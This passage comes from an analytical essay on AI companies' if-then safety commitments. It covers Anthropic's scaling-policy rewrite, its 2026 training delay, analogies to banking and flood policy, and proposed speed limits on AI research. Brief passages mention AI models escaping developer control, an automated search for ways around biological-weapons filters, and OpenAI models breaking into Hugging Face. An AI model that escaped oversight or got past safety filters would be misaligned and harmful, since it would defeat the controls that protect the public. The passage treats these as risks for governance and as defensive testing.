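Anthropic's log includes redlines (copies marked to show every change) for versions 2.2 and 3.1 through 3.4. It lists none for version 3.0, which Anthropic calls a comprehensive rewrite, so readers have to compare the old and new texts themselves.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, split the old policy into what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do and what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations pair capability thresholds with safeguards, much as the old policy did. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the latest version, Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

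The threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons shows the difference most clearly. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic expected the corresponding threshold to require a higher standard of safeguards, which it had yet to define, and it could not train or deploy a model that crossed the threshold without them. Version 3.4 recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers could not misuse or steal the model, which would probably require much tighter security than today's. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more kinds of request, and to advise policymakers.

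A duty to delay survives in an appendix about competitors, and it covers only models that Anthropic calls "highly capable", meaning roughly that they could automate the company's research or have dramatically accelerated AI progress. Even then, it applies in just two situations:

- Anthropic has such a model, or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. It will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
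- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. It will delay as needed until it matches their overall level of protection.

If even one close competitor is careless, neither situation applies and Anthropic has no duty to delay. Commercial pressure is likely to be strongest in that case. The company also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Besides testing its own models, as the old policy required, it must now assess its competitors' models and safeguards, to which it has far less access.

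The later amendments are smaller, but two of them affect the duty to stop. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) clarifies that Anthropic remains free to pause development even when the policy doesn't require it, whereas in 2023 the company had committed to pause. Version 3.2 gave the trust more say over external reviews, and version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel weapons. Version 3.4 clarified the threshold for automated research. A model would not cross it if AI tools were greatly speeding up the work but overall progress was steady or slowing because other sources of progress were running out. This further narrowed the duty to delay, which depends on that threshold. Anthropic argues that the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration, and admits that this idea has been hard to turn into a workable definition.

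One test for that threshold is whether the rate of progress has doubled, with automation as a plausible major cause. METR roughly estimated that Anthropic was already progressing at about that pace. So the one trigger that can still require a delay may already be very close, and it is also one of the hardest to judge.

### Whether Anthropic learned something or lost its nerve

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected, so it could seldom show outsiders that a model had crossed one. Second, American politics had turned against regulation, and governments had not stepped in as it had hoped. Third, one company might be unable to provide the safeguards for the highest levels. Anthropic cited RAND's judgement that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible"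 and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic says it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have gone against the spirit of the policy.

The ambiguity and the politics count as new information, because Anthropic could not have known in 2023 how its tests would perform or who would win the next election. The introduction to version 3.4 gives a collective action problem as the reason for the change, arguing that if one developer paused while others pressed on, the least careful would set the pace. But Anthropic had already considered careless rivals when it wrote version 1.0 and decided they were no excuse. This part of the reasoning therefore looks like time inconsistency, since the company is yielding to a danger it had foreseen and planned to resist.

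Two weeks before version 3.0 of its policy came out, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of its two thresholds for automating research, but that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule this out with confidence. Crossing that threshold would not have stopped the company, which already had most of the required safeguards, but crossing a higher one might have. Anthropic says it chose to restructure the policy before it reached those higher levels, and that the situation it feared, in which it paused and careless rivals went ahead, had not yet arisen.

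*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the website of the research organisation GovAI, also treats a commitment to pause as part of the old policy. Anthropic replaced that commitment before it came due, so nobody can say the company broke it. The effect on k is much the same as if it had, because a promise withdrawn in year three, however honourably, provides no response in year four. The announcement did at least tell governments and the public that the duty had ended, which a quiet breach would not have done.

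The policy also had an effect while it lasted. Anthropic credits it with making the company build classifiers that block weapons advice and have them ready in May 2025 at reasonable cost. The promise worked in this case, where the company could afford the safeguard and did not have to stop development.

### The clauses about rivals

Other companies had written their own exceptions by then. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to lower its safeguards if a competitor develops or releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework says that some safeguards do little good for society unless everyone adopts them, and that the company's adoption of its own protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

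| Policy | When the company may relax | What it must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 (2023) | A clearly bad actor threatens imminent global catastrophe | Consult governments and make the case publicly where possible |
| Anthropic 2.0 to 2.2 (2024–25) | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards and poses a serious risk | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
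| OpenAI (2025) | OpenAI has rigorously confirmed that a rival has such a model without comparable safeguards | Announce the change, find that it adds no meaningful risk, and stay more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | Other developers don't adopt similar protocols | No stated conditions |
| Anthropic 3.0 to 3.4 (2026) | No exception needed, because the duty to delay lapses if a close rival is careless | Explain its reasoning in a published risk report |

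OpenAI's clause is the most demanding of those written since 2023. To use it, the company has to wait until the rival has acted, tell the public, and remain the safer of the two. Anthropic's 2024 clause could take effect based on a prediction about a rival, and Google DeepMind's wording leaves almost everything to the company's judgement.

These clauses rest on an argument about marginal risk, the risk a company adds to what others are already causing. The argument's strength depends on the kind of danger. Suppose there are five developers, and a terrorist needs only one poorly protected model. The chance of an attack is zero if all five protect their models and 5 percent if at least one doesn't. The first company to drop its safeguards adds five percentage points. Each of the other four can then drop its own and truthfully say that it has added no risk.

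Restoring safeguards is much harder than relaxing them. Once all five companies have relaxed theirs, none can reduce the risk by restoring its own, so none has a reason to go first. An exception meant for one bad actor can therefore leave every company at the bad actor's standard until all five act together to undo it. The unsafe practice is then entrenched, and each company can reach this point by reasoning correctly from its own policy.

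The argument is much weaker for a model that escapes its developer's control. If each unprotected model has a 1 percent chance of escaping, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of five escapes is about 5 percent, and each company that relaxes its safeguards adds almost a full percentage point. A competitor's unprotected model does not make one's own safer. An escape clause that treats these dangers alike is therefore too broad, and neither Anthropic's 2024 footnote nor Google DeepMind's general statement distinguishes between them.

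### Whether it helps to stop alone

Besides marginal risk, Anthropic argues in its defence that if a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the careful one falls behind, can no longer do safety research on the best models, and has less influence over laws and industry practice. The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026) reports the company's warning in June that a unilateral slowdown could backfire in this way and make everyone less safe. Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, adds in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

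Amodei also describes a more hopeful mechanism he calls the Race to the Top. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice after a few such messages. He thinks this works best for the company in the lead, but admits that leading also speeds up the whole field.

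Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a leader who races to set a good example draws others into racing as well as into the good practices. He thinks the harm outweighs the benefit because the practices are still nowhere near good enough. He also points out that Amodei concedes that setting an example works to some extent from second place. The company claims that it has often given up revenue for its mission, and Mowshowitz says that sometimes it has and sometimes it hasn't.

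The defence is strongest when a company would have to stop for a long time and its rivals are close behind and careless. It is weaker for a short stop, or for a company with a comfortable lead. It is also awkward for the if-then argument. If stopping alone does harm, the 2023 promise was a mistake when Anthropic made it, and outsiders were wrong to take comfort from it. If stopping alone does good, Anthropic has abandoned something valuable. In either case, a single company's promise to stop gave the public less protection than it appeared to.

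### The delay of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, nine months after Anthropic gave up most of its duty to stop, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the central passage of the announcement. The company had recently decided that the next generation of models would need a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, and it wanted the six weeks mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. No incident, or credible suspicion of one, had prompted the decision.

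*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company is also pausing the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security can keep up. The pause is to last until the company's filters against misuse improve. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) adds that Anthropic could extend the delay if it was still dissatisfied in January. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. It would also try waiting 14 days before using a significantly stronger model to help develop the next one.

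The company gave something up by delaying, and did so within two weeks of its stock market debut. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that the share sale raised a record $81 billion. According to Nolan, the shares rose by about 7 percent when the market opened, although a pessimist about the power problem would have predicted that a company with new shareholders would find it almost impossible to hold back its main product. Investors may have thought the delay too short to matter, or have been reacting to other news, such as rumours of a breakthrough in code-breaking. Their reaction to a six-week delay is weak evidence of how they would react to a year-long one.

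Anthropic's published triggers do not seem to have required any of it. The company must delay in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead, but Amodei writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The second is when it has strong evidence that every close competitor has its risks contained, which would have been hard to get after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. Anthropic was left with the freedom to pause that it had spelled out in version 3.1.

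The decision resembles an if-then commitment because it has a condition (training the next generation), a required standard, and a delay until the company meets that standard. But the company set the higher standard shortly before applying it, judged for itself that it fell short, and will decide when it has done enough. A commitment made in advance is supposed to keep those judgements away from people under pressure. This time those people chose to be cautious, but the policy would not have stopped them from choosing otherwise.

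Anthropic had chosen a longer delay before it had a scaling policy. Amodei told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that the company held back its first Claude model for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe such a new technology would be. Cautious leaders may delay a model with or without a written trigger, so the episodes of caution are poor evidence that the triggers work. Better evidence would be a company stopping when its leaders plainly did not want to, and the record of Anthropic's policy contains no such case.

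In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5 to 7 percent of its length. The figure is plausible because Anthropic's smaller-scale research and everyone else's work continue during the delay. It supports the view that one company can do little to slow the field by stopping. It also makes a short stop look less dangerous than Anthropic's general argument suggests, since a delay that barely changes when dangerous capabilities arrive can hardly have given less careful rivals a decisive lead.

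The estimate covers only part of the delay's purpose. Anthropic wanted stronger security for a particular model before creating it, and six weeks of work on that could be worthwhile even if the rest of the world didn't slow down at all. Outsiders will find it difficult to judge how much the work achieved unless the company publishes the standard it was trying to reach.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, had made a similar complaint about temporary slowdowns in September. He told Fortune (2026) that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. Amodei seems to agree at least partly with this remedy. Ortutay reports that he called for laws "blocking the training or deployment" of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Such laws would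 apply an if-then commitment to every company, so a careful company would no longer have to stop alone.

### A trigger that binds the supervisor

American banking has had a law of this kind, called prompt corrective action, since 1991. It is based on a bank's capital, which is roughly what the owners would have left if the bank paid everyone it owed. Losses reduce capital first. When it runs out, further losses fall on depositors or on the government fund that insures them.

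Congress passed the law because supervisors had repeatedly failed to act. At the start of the 1980s, high interest rates ruined many savings and loan associations, which had to pay depositors more than they earned on old fixed-rate mortgages. Their supervisors responded with forbearance, letting weak institutions stay open in the hope that they would recover. They cut the capital requirement from 5 percent to 3 percent and loosened the accounting rules. Closing every insolvent lender would have cost more than the insurance fund had. Owners with nothing left to lose had a strong incentive to gamble with insured deposits, and many did. Timothy Curry and Lynn Shibut, of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), later estimated the cost to taxpayers at about $124 billion.

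This was a time-inconsistency problem for the supervisors. Threatening to close weak lenders is worthwhile because it keeps all lenders careful. But on any given day, closing one means a certain and public loss, while waiting might lead to no loss at all. This was enough to keep supervisors waiting for years, even without corruption.

The 1991 law took away much of the choice. It sorts banks by their capital and tells supervisors what they must do about each group. These were the thresholds during the 2008 financial crisis:

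| Category | Total capital, as a share of risk-weighted assets | Core capital, as a share of risk-weighted assets | Core capital, as a share of all assets | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 6% or more | 5% or more | No restrictions |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | 4% or more | Limits on deposits raised through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | Below 4% | The bank must submit a plan to restore its capital, normally within 45 days, and faces limits on growth, acquisitions and new branches |
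| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | Below 3% | Supervisors must also take stronger steps, such as forcing a sale of shares or a merger, or replacing managers |
| Critically undercapitalised | – | – | Tangible equity of 2% or less | Supervisors must put the bank into receivership or conservatorship within 90 days, unless they and the FDIC agree that another course is better |

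Core capital is the part best able to absorb losses, and risk-weighting counts safe assets, such as government bonds, for less than risky loans. Failing one measure is enough to put a bank in a lower category. Most large banks must now meet somewhat higher figures, which regulators brought in from 2015. Even this law has an escape clause, in the last row, but the bank cannot use it, and two public bodies have to agree before it applies.

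The Government Accountability Office, which investigates public programmes for Congress, reviewed the law in 2011. More than 300 banks had failed in the previous three years, and supervisors had used prompt corrective action about ten times as often as before the crisis. Yet every failed bank that had gone through the process for lack of capital cost the insurance fund money. As a share of the banks' assets, these losses were about as large as those from failed banks that had never gone through it.

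The main problem was the trigger, because capital is a lagging indicator. A bank can go on counting a doubtful loan at nearly full value until the borrower stops paying, so much of the money was already gone by the time the ratio fell below the threshold. The review found that other signs, such as a heavy concentration in one type of lending, could have given earlier warning. Supervisors had noticed problems at many of these banks well before they failed, but at that stage the law let them decide how to respond, and they acted inconsistently, sometimes late and sometimes not at all.

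The comparison of losses is an imperfect test because banks that went through the process may have differed from those that failed too suddenly to enter it, and nobody knows what 2008 would have cost under the old regime. Supervisors told the reviewers that the law was still useful as a backstop. Even so, the finding suggests that a legislature can get supervisors to act on trouble once they detect it, yet leave the problem of detecting it unsolved.

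In the worked example, a law that raised k from 0.5 to 1 while d stayed at 0.7 would cut the expected cost from 27.5 to 19.8. But a supervisor must be able to measure a legal trigger and defend it in court, and the measures that meet that standard may give their signal late. If switching to a legal trigger halved d to 0.35, the expected cost would return to 27.5, erasing the benefit of enforcement.

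The review recommended that regulators consider adding triggers tied to specific unsafe practices, which would force them to act before capital fell. The law already escalates in steps, and this may be the feature most worth copying for AI. A supervisor who must start by requiring a plan and limiting growth has an easier decision than one who can only close the bank. Most AI company policies go from permission to a halt with little in between, which makes the halt harder to order.

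An AI supervisor would also need something to measure. Banks file accounts every quarter under common rules, and supervisors can use these to calculate capital ratios. No comparable figure exists for a model's ability to help someone build a weapon. The closest substitute is the computing power used in training, which is available early but, unlike a capital ratio, is a very poor guide to whether anything is wrong.

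## Whether a conditional stop keeps AI development malleable

Suppose an AI supervisor did have something reliable to measure, its list covered the right dangers, its tests detected them well in advance, and every company stopped when it should. All five premises of the argument would then hold, and companies would hold back each dangerous model until its safeguards were ready. But Collingridge also wanted people to be able to change the course of a technology without too much difficulty, even after it had spread. Such changes could become harder while AI companies kept every promise in their scaling policies.

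### Collingridge's own remedy

Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, advised people to put less effort into predicting a technology's social effects and more into keeping the technology easy to change. Genus and Stirling trace this advice to the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that science advances by finding out which theories are wrong. Collingridge took the same view of decisions. He opposed what he called justificationism, the belief that a decision is rational only if someone can fully justify it. Hardly any early decision about a technology would pass that test, so he asked how bad the consequences of being wrong would be.

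He had several terms for what makes a mistake affordable:

- Corrigibility is the ease with which people can put a particular mistake right.
- Controllability is broader. It is how effectively, cheaply and quickly a society can redirect the whole course of a technology.
- Control cost, the price of correcting a mistake, is low when a decision is easy to control. If nobody can estimate it, Collingridge preferred options with low fixed costs, because less money is lost if the decision was wrong.
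- Flexibility is the range of alternatives that a decision leaves open for later.
- Insensitivity to error means that people discover and remedy a mistake quickly, and that it costs them little more than the right choice would have.

An invented example from electricity supply shows how these are connected. A region expects to need another 1,000 megawatts in ten years. It can order one large power station that takes ten years to build, or ten small ones that take two years each. If demand grows by only 600 megawatts, a region that ordered the large station learns this after spending most of the money. A region that chose small stations builds six and stops. Its electricity probably costs more, but Collingridge accepted this loss of economies of scale in exchange for flexibility.

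Real planners seldom saw the choice this way, because they were in what Collingridge called a hedging circle. They feared a shortage far more than a surplus, so they assumed high growth in demand and met the forecast with large stations, which they already had experience of. Consumers responded to the plentiful supply by using more electricity, so demand grew much as forecast, and the planners could forecast growth again. The same fear kept small stations and energy efficiency looking like the riskier investments.

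Nobody has shown that AI companies are in the same circle, but the conditions for it exist. A company builds data centres because it expects huge demand and fears having too little computing power or falling behind a rival. The new capacity makes AI cheaper and more widely available, people find more uses for it, and the growth seems to confirm the forecast. Electricity forecasts are part of this too. Goldman Sachs expects data centres' demand for power to grow by 170 percent between 2025 and 2030, according to a summary that accompanies EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Demand may also be growing because AI is useful, as electricity was.

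### How a conditional stop measures up

A conditional stop does well on corrigibility. If tests find a dangerous ability before release, the developer can hold the model back before any customer depends on it. Even after release, a company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it or add a filter for every user at once, whereas oil companies could not withdraw leaded petrol already in people's tanks.

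A conditional stop does less for controllability, because the developer waits until the safeguards are ready and then carries on in the same direction. Someone who thinks the industry should build specialised tools for medicine or engineering instead of ever more general models gains nothing from the wait.

A conditional stop doesn't create alternatives, so it adds little flexibility beyond the delay itself. Collingridge thought competition tends to reduce the number of options. Rivals can become so sure that one technology is the future that they compete only to improve it and stop exploring others. AI companies with scaling policies can still compete to develop the same approach until one reaches a trigger.

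If-then commitments are attractive because they need not slow AI development while their conditions are unmet. But this also lets investment in AI and dependence on it build up at full speed, which can make the technology harder to control later.

In the worked example, even a rule that always worked lost its whole advantage once a response cost 100 units instead of 40. If entrenchment raises the cost of a response by 20 percent a year, it reaches about 100 units in five years (40 × 1.2⁵ ≈ 99.5). At 50 percent a year, it takes a little over two years.

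If the trigger arrives later than that, society would have done better to restrict the technology at the start, even though someone named the right danger, detected it in time and acted. Over those five years, the rule's expected cost would rise from 13.2 to 30, so it would be worth spending up to 16.8 units to keep the cost of a response at 40. If-then commitments rarely include such spending, apart from preparing the safeguards themselves.

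### What builds up before a trigger is reached

In February 2026, Amazon told investors it expected to spend about $200 billion on capital projects that year. Alphabet, Google's parent company, expected to spend $175 billion to $185 billion. Not all of this money is for AI, but both companies named AI as a main reason for the spending. Data centres have most of Collingridge's warning signs, including large units, heavy capital spending and specialised infrastructure.

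Investors expect a return on such sums. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was preparing for its stock market listing by advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. He argues that a few lightly regulated companies racing for customers and capital are likely to produce the worst outcomes. A company that has sold shares by advertising such a market will find it harder to announce an indefinite delay to its next product.

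Use of AI has also grown. OpenAI said in February 2026 that more than 900 million people used ChatGPT every week. Anthropic acknowledges in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of its safety goals, that people increasingly rely on AI models to write high-stakes code.

Entrenchment through customer dependence affects a conditional stop differently from entrenchment through investment. Most stops would hold back the next model and leave the current one running, so customers who depend on the current model would keep it. Their dependence matters much more if a company has to withdraw a model after release. Investment is the bigger obstacle to holding back the next model, because companies built data centres expecting to train and sell it.

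Some steps cannot be reversed, however much anyone spends. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers. About a week later, someone posted them online for anyone to download, and Meta's takedown requests could not retrieve the copies people had already made. A company that publishes weights deliberately cannot recall them either. If it later discovers that the model is dangerous, or that someone has made it dangerous with further training, it can only withhold later releases.

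Research results are also hard to take back. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns of a "software overhang". If a rule delays training runs but lets companies keep improving their methods, the improvements pile up unused. Capabilities could then jump when a training run goes ahead, and rivals could steal the improvements in the meantime. A stop of this kind would turn several small steps into one large one, the opposite of what Collingridge advised. It might also use up much of the margin that a warning test depends on.

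### Choosing a path and following it safely

Genus and Stirling warn of a related weakness in responsible innovation, a movement that asks researchers and companies to anticipate the effects of their work and involve the public. The movement may focus more on how to carry out an established plan than on which plan to follow, a point they credit to the STEPS Centre, a British research centre. Their examples include European Union policies that treat innovation as good in itself, regardless of its kind or the alternatives it rules out.

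If-then commitments are open to the same criticism. A scaling policy sets out the security and testing that a more powerful general model needs, on the assumption that the company will try to build one. Amodei defends this emphasis. With many companies and countries able to build powerful AI, he writes, "the 'how' matters enormously", because the chance of a disaster depends on how developers train and test their models and on whether they hold them back. He considers a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, and someone who agrees will reasonably concentrate on developing AI safely.

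The critics also face a difficulty, because somebody has to choose the path. Genus and Stirling admit that Collingridge never explained how to decide who is affected by a technology, or how those people could influence decisions when others have far more power. They draw a modest policy from his work, which is that governments should avoid giving favoured technologies generous subsidies and tax breaks, and should keep alternatives available. A government could do both and also require if-then commitments, but if it requires only the commitments, companies will still choose the path.

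### The case for delay as an option kept open

Defenders of if-then commitments can answer in Collingridge's terms that preparing to delay a model keeps an option open. Before anyone can delay a model, a company needs the money to wait and a government needs a way to check that its rivals are waiting too. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, makes a similar case for the whole industry. It asks the US government to support international work on the tools needed for a deliberate slowdown. The signatories think society may need "the option to buy time" and does not yet have it.

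Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, likewise treats restraint as an ability. He calls it capability restraint and ranks it as one of three factors in developing AI safely, along with the ability to build new systems safely and the ability to judge their risks. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic but was writing for himself.)

Security against theft also keeps options open, because nobody can recall a stolen model. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that it could move its work to isolated computer networks within the next year or two. By October, it had built prototypes of isolated environments and run its usual workloads in them, mainly to find out how much productivity it would lose. Collingridge would probably have approved of measuring this loss before having to accept it. The prototypes did not have physical security to match, and Anthropic says it put other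 work first.

The company has also shortened the time it takes to discover some mistakes. It built an automated system to look for ways around its biological weapons filters and compared it with people competing for cash rewards. In 24 comparisons, covering eight questions on each of three generations of filters, the automated system won 23 and tied one. It took one or two days, while people had taken weeks or months. Finding mistakes faster is part of insensitivity to error, though a flaw in a filter is much easier to find than a danger missing from the list.

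Collingridge's remedy also works poorly against urgent dangers. He thought people should avoid decisions that they can't take in small steps, and he wanted groups with different interests to share power, each with a veto. Genus and Stirling concede that this fits badly with problems such as climate change, which seem to call for large changes quickly. It fits even worse with a danger that could kill millions of people at once, because nobody can learn about it by trial and error. Any one group could also veto an emergency stop. With an if-then commitment, people can at least agree on the terms of a large step before the emergency.

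Still, his advice could lead to the stricter conclusion that if even one mistake with a technology would be intolerable, no one should build it until they understand it better. Westover (2026) takes a similar position in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, wanting governments to seek an international ban until there is a science of building powerful AI safely. Collingridge's ideas don't settle whether a ban would be better than a trigger, since a worldwide ban would itself be a very large step.

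### Prepared alternatives in Dutch flood policy

Dutch flood planners also use triggers, but they prepare several courses of action and keep them affordable. Mengesha and colleagues cite Dutch flood policy as an example of monitoring and adapting rather than predicting and then acting. The planners don't know how fast the sea will rise, so they try to avoid decisions that make sense for only one forecast.

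Marjolijn Haasnoot and three colleagues described the method in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways* (2013). For each possible measure, planners work out how much change it can handle before it is no longer good enough, which they call its tipping point. They then draw a map rather like that of an underground railway, where the lines are measures and the stations are points at which a government could switch from one to another. They choose signposts to monitor, such as sea level, and triggers for beginning the switch. A trigger has to come well before the tipping point, because the next measure takes time to build.

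The IJsselmeer, a large lake behind a dam in the north of the Netherlands, is a good example. Surplus water drains into the sea by gravity at low tide, and as the sea rises there is less time for it to drain. In 2008, a government committee recommended raising the lake by up to 1.5 metres, which would have affected dikes, harbours and towns all around the shore. In 2014, the government decided instead to add pumps to the dam, keep the average winter level the same until 2050, and leave open the option of letting the lake rise somewhat after that. This plan avoids paying for a metre and a half of unnecessary work if the sea rises slowly, and if it rises quickly, engineers can add pumps while the government prepares something bigger.

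The Dutch also work to make later changes easier before they reach any trigger. They have reserved land along the rivers for future flood works, so that nobody builds a town there first. This directly addresses Kydland and Prescott's problem of houses on the flood plain. Since 2012, a law has provided for a special fund and for a commissioner to oversee the programme, and the government reviews the main strategies every six years.

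An AI company that reaches a trigger has usually planned only one response, which is to finish the safeguards and then continue. A scaling policy more like the Dutch plans would describe other responses and what each requires in advance. For instance, the company might keep an older model ready to replace a newer one, or move computing power from research to serving customers. The policy would also list investments to avoid for now because they would make those changes too expensive.

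The comparison has limits, because a six-year review is much too slow for AI and other countries gain no advantage when the Dutch put off raising a dike. Signposts can also fail in flood planning, since extreme river floods are so rare that a trend may take decades to appear in the records. But a country that has already reserved the land can act on weaker evidence, because it loses less if it is wrong.

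### Limiting the pace of research

Late in 2026, proposals began to address the speed of AI research as well as the dangers of particular models. Anthropic's October 19 roadmap update acknowledged that its policy proposals had so far focused on blocking or deterring the deployment of dangerous systems. It said governments might also need to target the pace of development, because AI that automates AI research could make progress too fast for safety work and governance to keep up. The company committed to publishing options for policymakers by January 15, 2027, or explaining why it had decided not to.

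Amodei had argued the previous month in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that capabilities should advance more slowly so that risk prevention can catch up. The law he called for in November has five principles, including the capability thresholds and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes the proposed speed limit. A company that develops a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. A qualified government agency could make the wait much longer. In the 14-day version that Anthropic is trying, its staff can still use the model for safety and security work, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*.

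*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) compares three ways to slow AI down. Input limits reduce resources such as computing power, safety gates require a developer to meet a standard before going further, and speed limits allow only so much progress at a time. If-then commitments are safety gates. A speed limit, by contrast, makes the developer wait whether or not anyone has found a danger, so it gives some protection against dangers nobody has named. It still requires someone to decide when a model is "significantly" more capable, but that is probably easier than deciding whether the model could help a novice make a weapon.

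Westover explains why safety gates might slow development too late. A driver heading for a cliff could plan to brake near the edge, but the brakes may work less well than expected, even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is. He adds that rivals have little reason to believe a company's promise to stop in the future, while slowing down now shows that the company is serious. If the stop has no set date, governments may also have too little time to arrange an international agreement.

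Lifland estimates how much a speed limit would delay two milestones: AI that can fully automate AI research, and AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate the delay to superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, study an input limit, under which companies could use only 15 percent of their computing power for research on new capabilities.

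| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks to automated AI research and 4 weeks to automated white-collar work (Lifland); 37 days to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60-day wait | 126 days to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60-to-90-day wait | About 2 months to automated AI research and 3.5 to 5 months to automated white-collar work (Lifland) |
| 15 percent cap on computing power for capabilities research, from January 2027 | About a year to an "intelligence explosion" (Larsen and Dean) |

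The estimates are not fully independent, because Gould and Bostock used a model made by the AI Futures Project, the group to which Lifland, Larsen and Dean belong. Lifland also stresses that his figures are very uncertain, and he assumed that companies would apply the wait to every small improvement. The general pattern is still believable. A waiting period has a limited effect because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock point out that Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two, but 126 days is about a third of a year.

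A speed limit meets Collingridge's criteria better than these figures suggest. It is a small step that a government can repeat, lengthen or abandon, and each use reveals its drawbacks. Lifland values the 14-day version partly as practice. An agency that already enforces a 60-day wait could probably extend it to 180 days more easily than it could impose a first wait during a crisis. Leicht warns that without such preparation, alarmed politicians may turn to blunter measures, such as closing a laboratory or banning all new models.

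But even a short wait hurts a company that is racing its competitors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) notes that 14 days is far less than the 60 to 90 that Amodei recommends for everyone, and links the difference to pressure from investors. A wait is also hard to enforce, because a company could use the new model on computers that the auditors don't know about, or sell access to it and bring the resulting research back in. Lifland therefore wants outside auditors to verify how companies use all of their computing power. Leicht thinks input limits would also be fairly easy to game.

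A cap on computing power might entrench AI in a different way. Unlike a nuclear power station, a data centre can do other work. In an example from Larsen and Dean, capabilities research falls from 64 to 19 percent of a company's computing power, while the share that serves customers rises from 19 to 51 percent. The company can sell the capacity it no longer uses for research, so a slowdown costs less than the size of the investment would suggest. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States is also in a position to slow down, because it has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China.

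Yet if companies devote much more of their computing power to customers, people will come to depend on existing models faster. For gradual harms, like those of the car, this could worsen the power problem even as slower research eases the information problem. People would have longer to learn how each generation of models affects them, and lawmakers might be able to pass a bill before the next generation arrived. But by then many more people and businesses would have a reason to oppose the bill.

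## Whether entrenchment moves to whoever sets the triggers

People come to depend on rules as well as on technologies. Once a company has hired staff to test for a trigger and a legislature has passed a law based on the same idea, changing the trigger disrupts their work too. If-then commitments might therefore keep AI open to change only by giving lasting influence over it to whoever wrote the triggers. So far, AI companies have written most of them.

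This worry contains three claims that are easy to run together:

- Whoever drafts the triggers gains power over which harms count, because a harm without a trigger never stops anything.
- The wording sets hard. Tests, jobs and laws grow up around a trigger until changing it is slow and expensive, even for people who know it is wrong.
- The drafter keeps a free hand. A company that can rewrite its triggers whenever it likes has fixed nothing.

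Power over the list of triggers could accompany either of the other two problems. But those two, triggers that are hard to revise and drafters who can revise them freely, are opposites, and fixing one tends to cause the other. If a company can easily revise a trigger it wrote, the trigger does not bind it, but if revision is hard, the trigger cannot keep up with what researchers learn about AI, which is a great deal each year.

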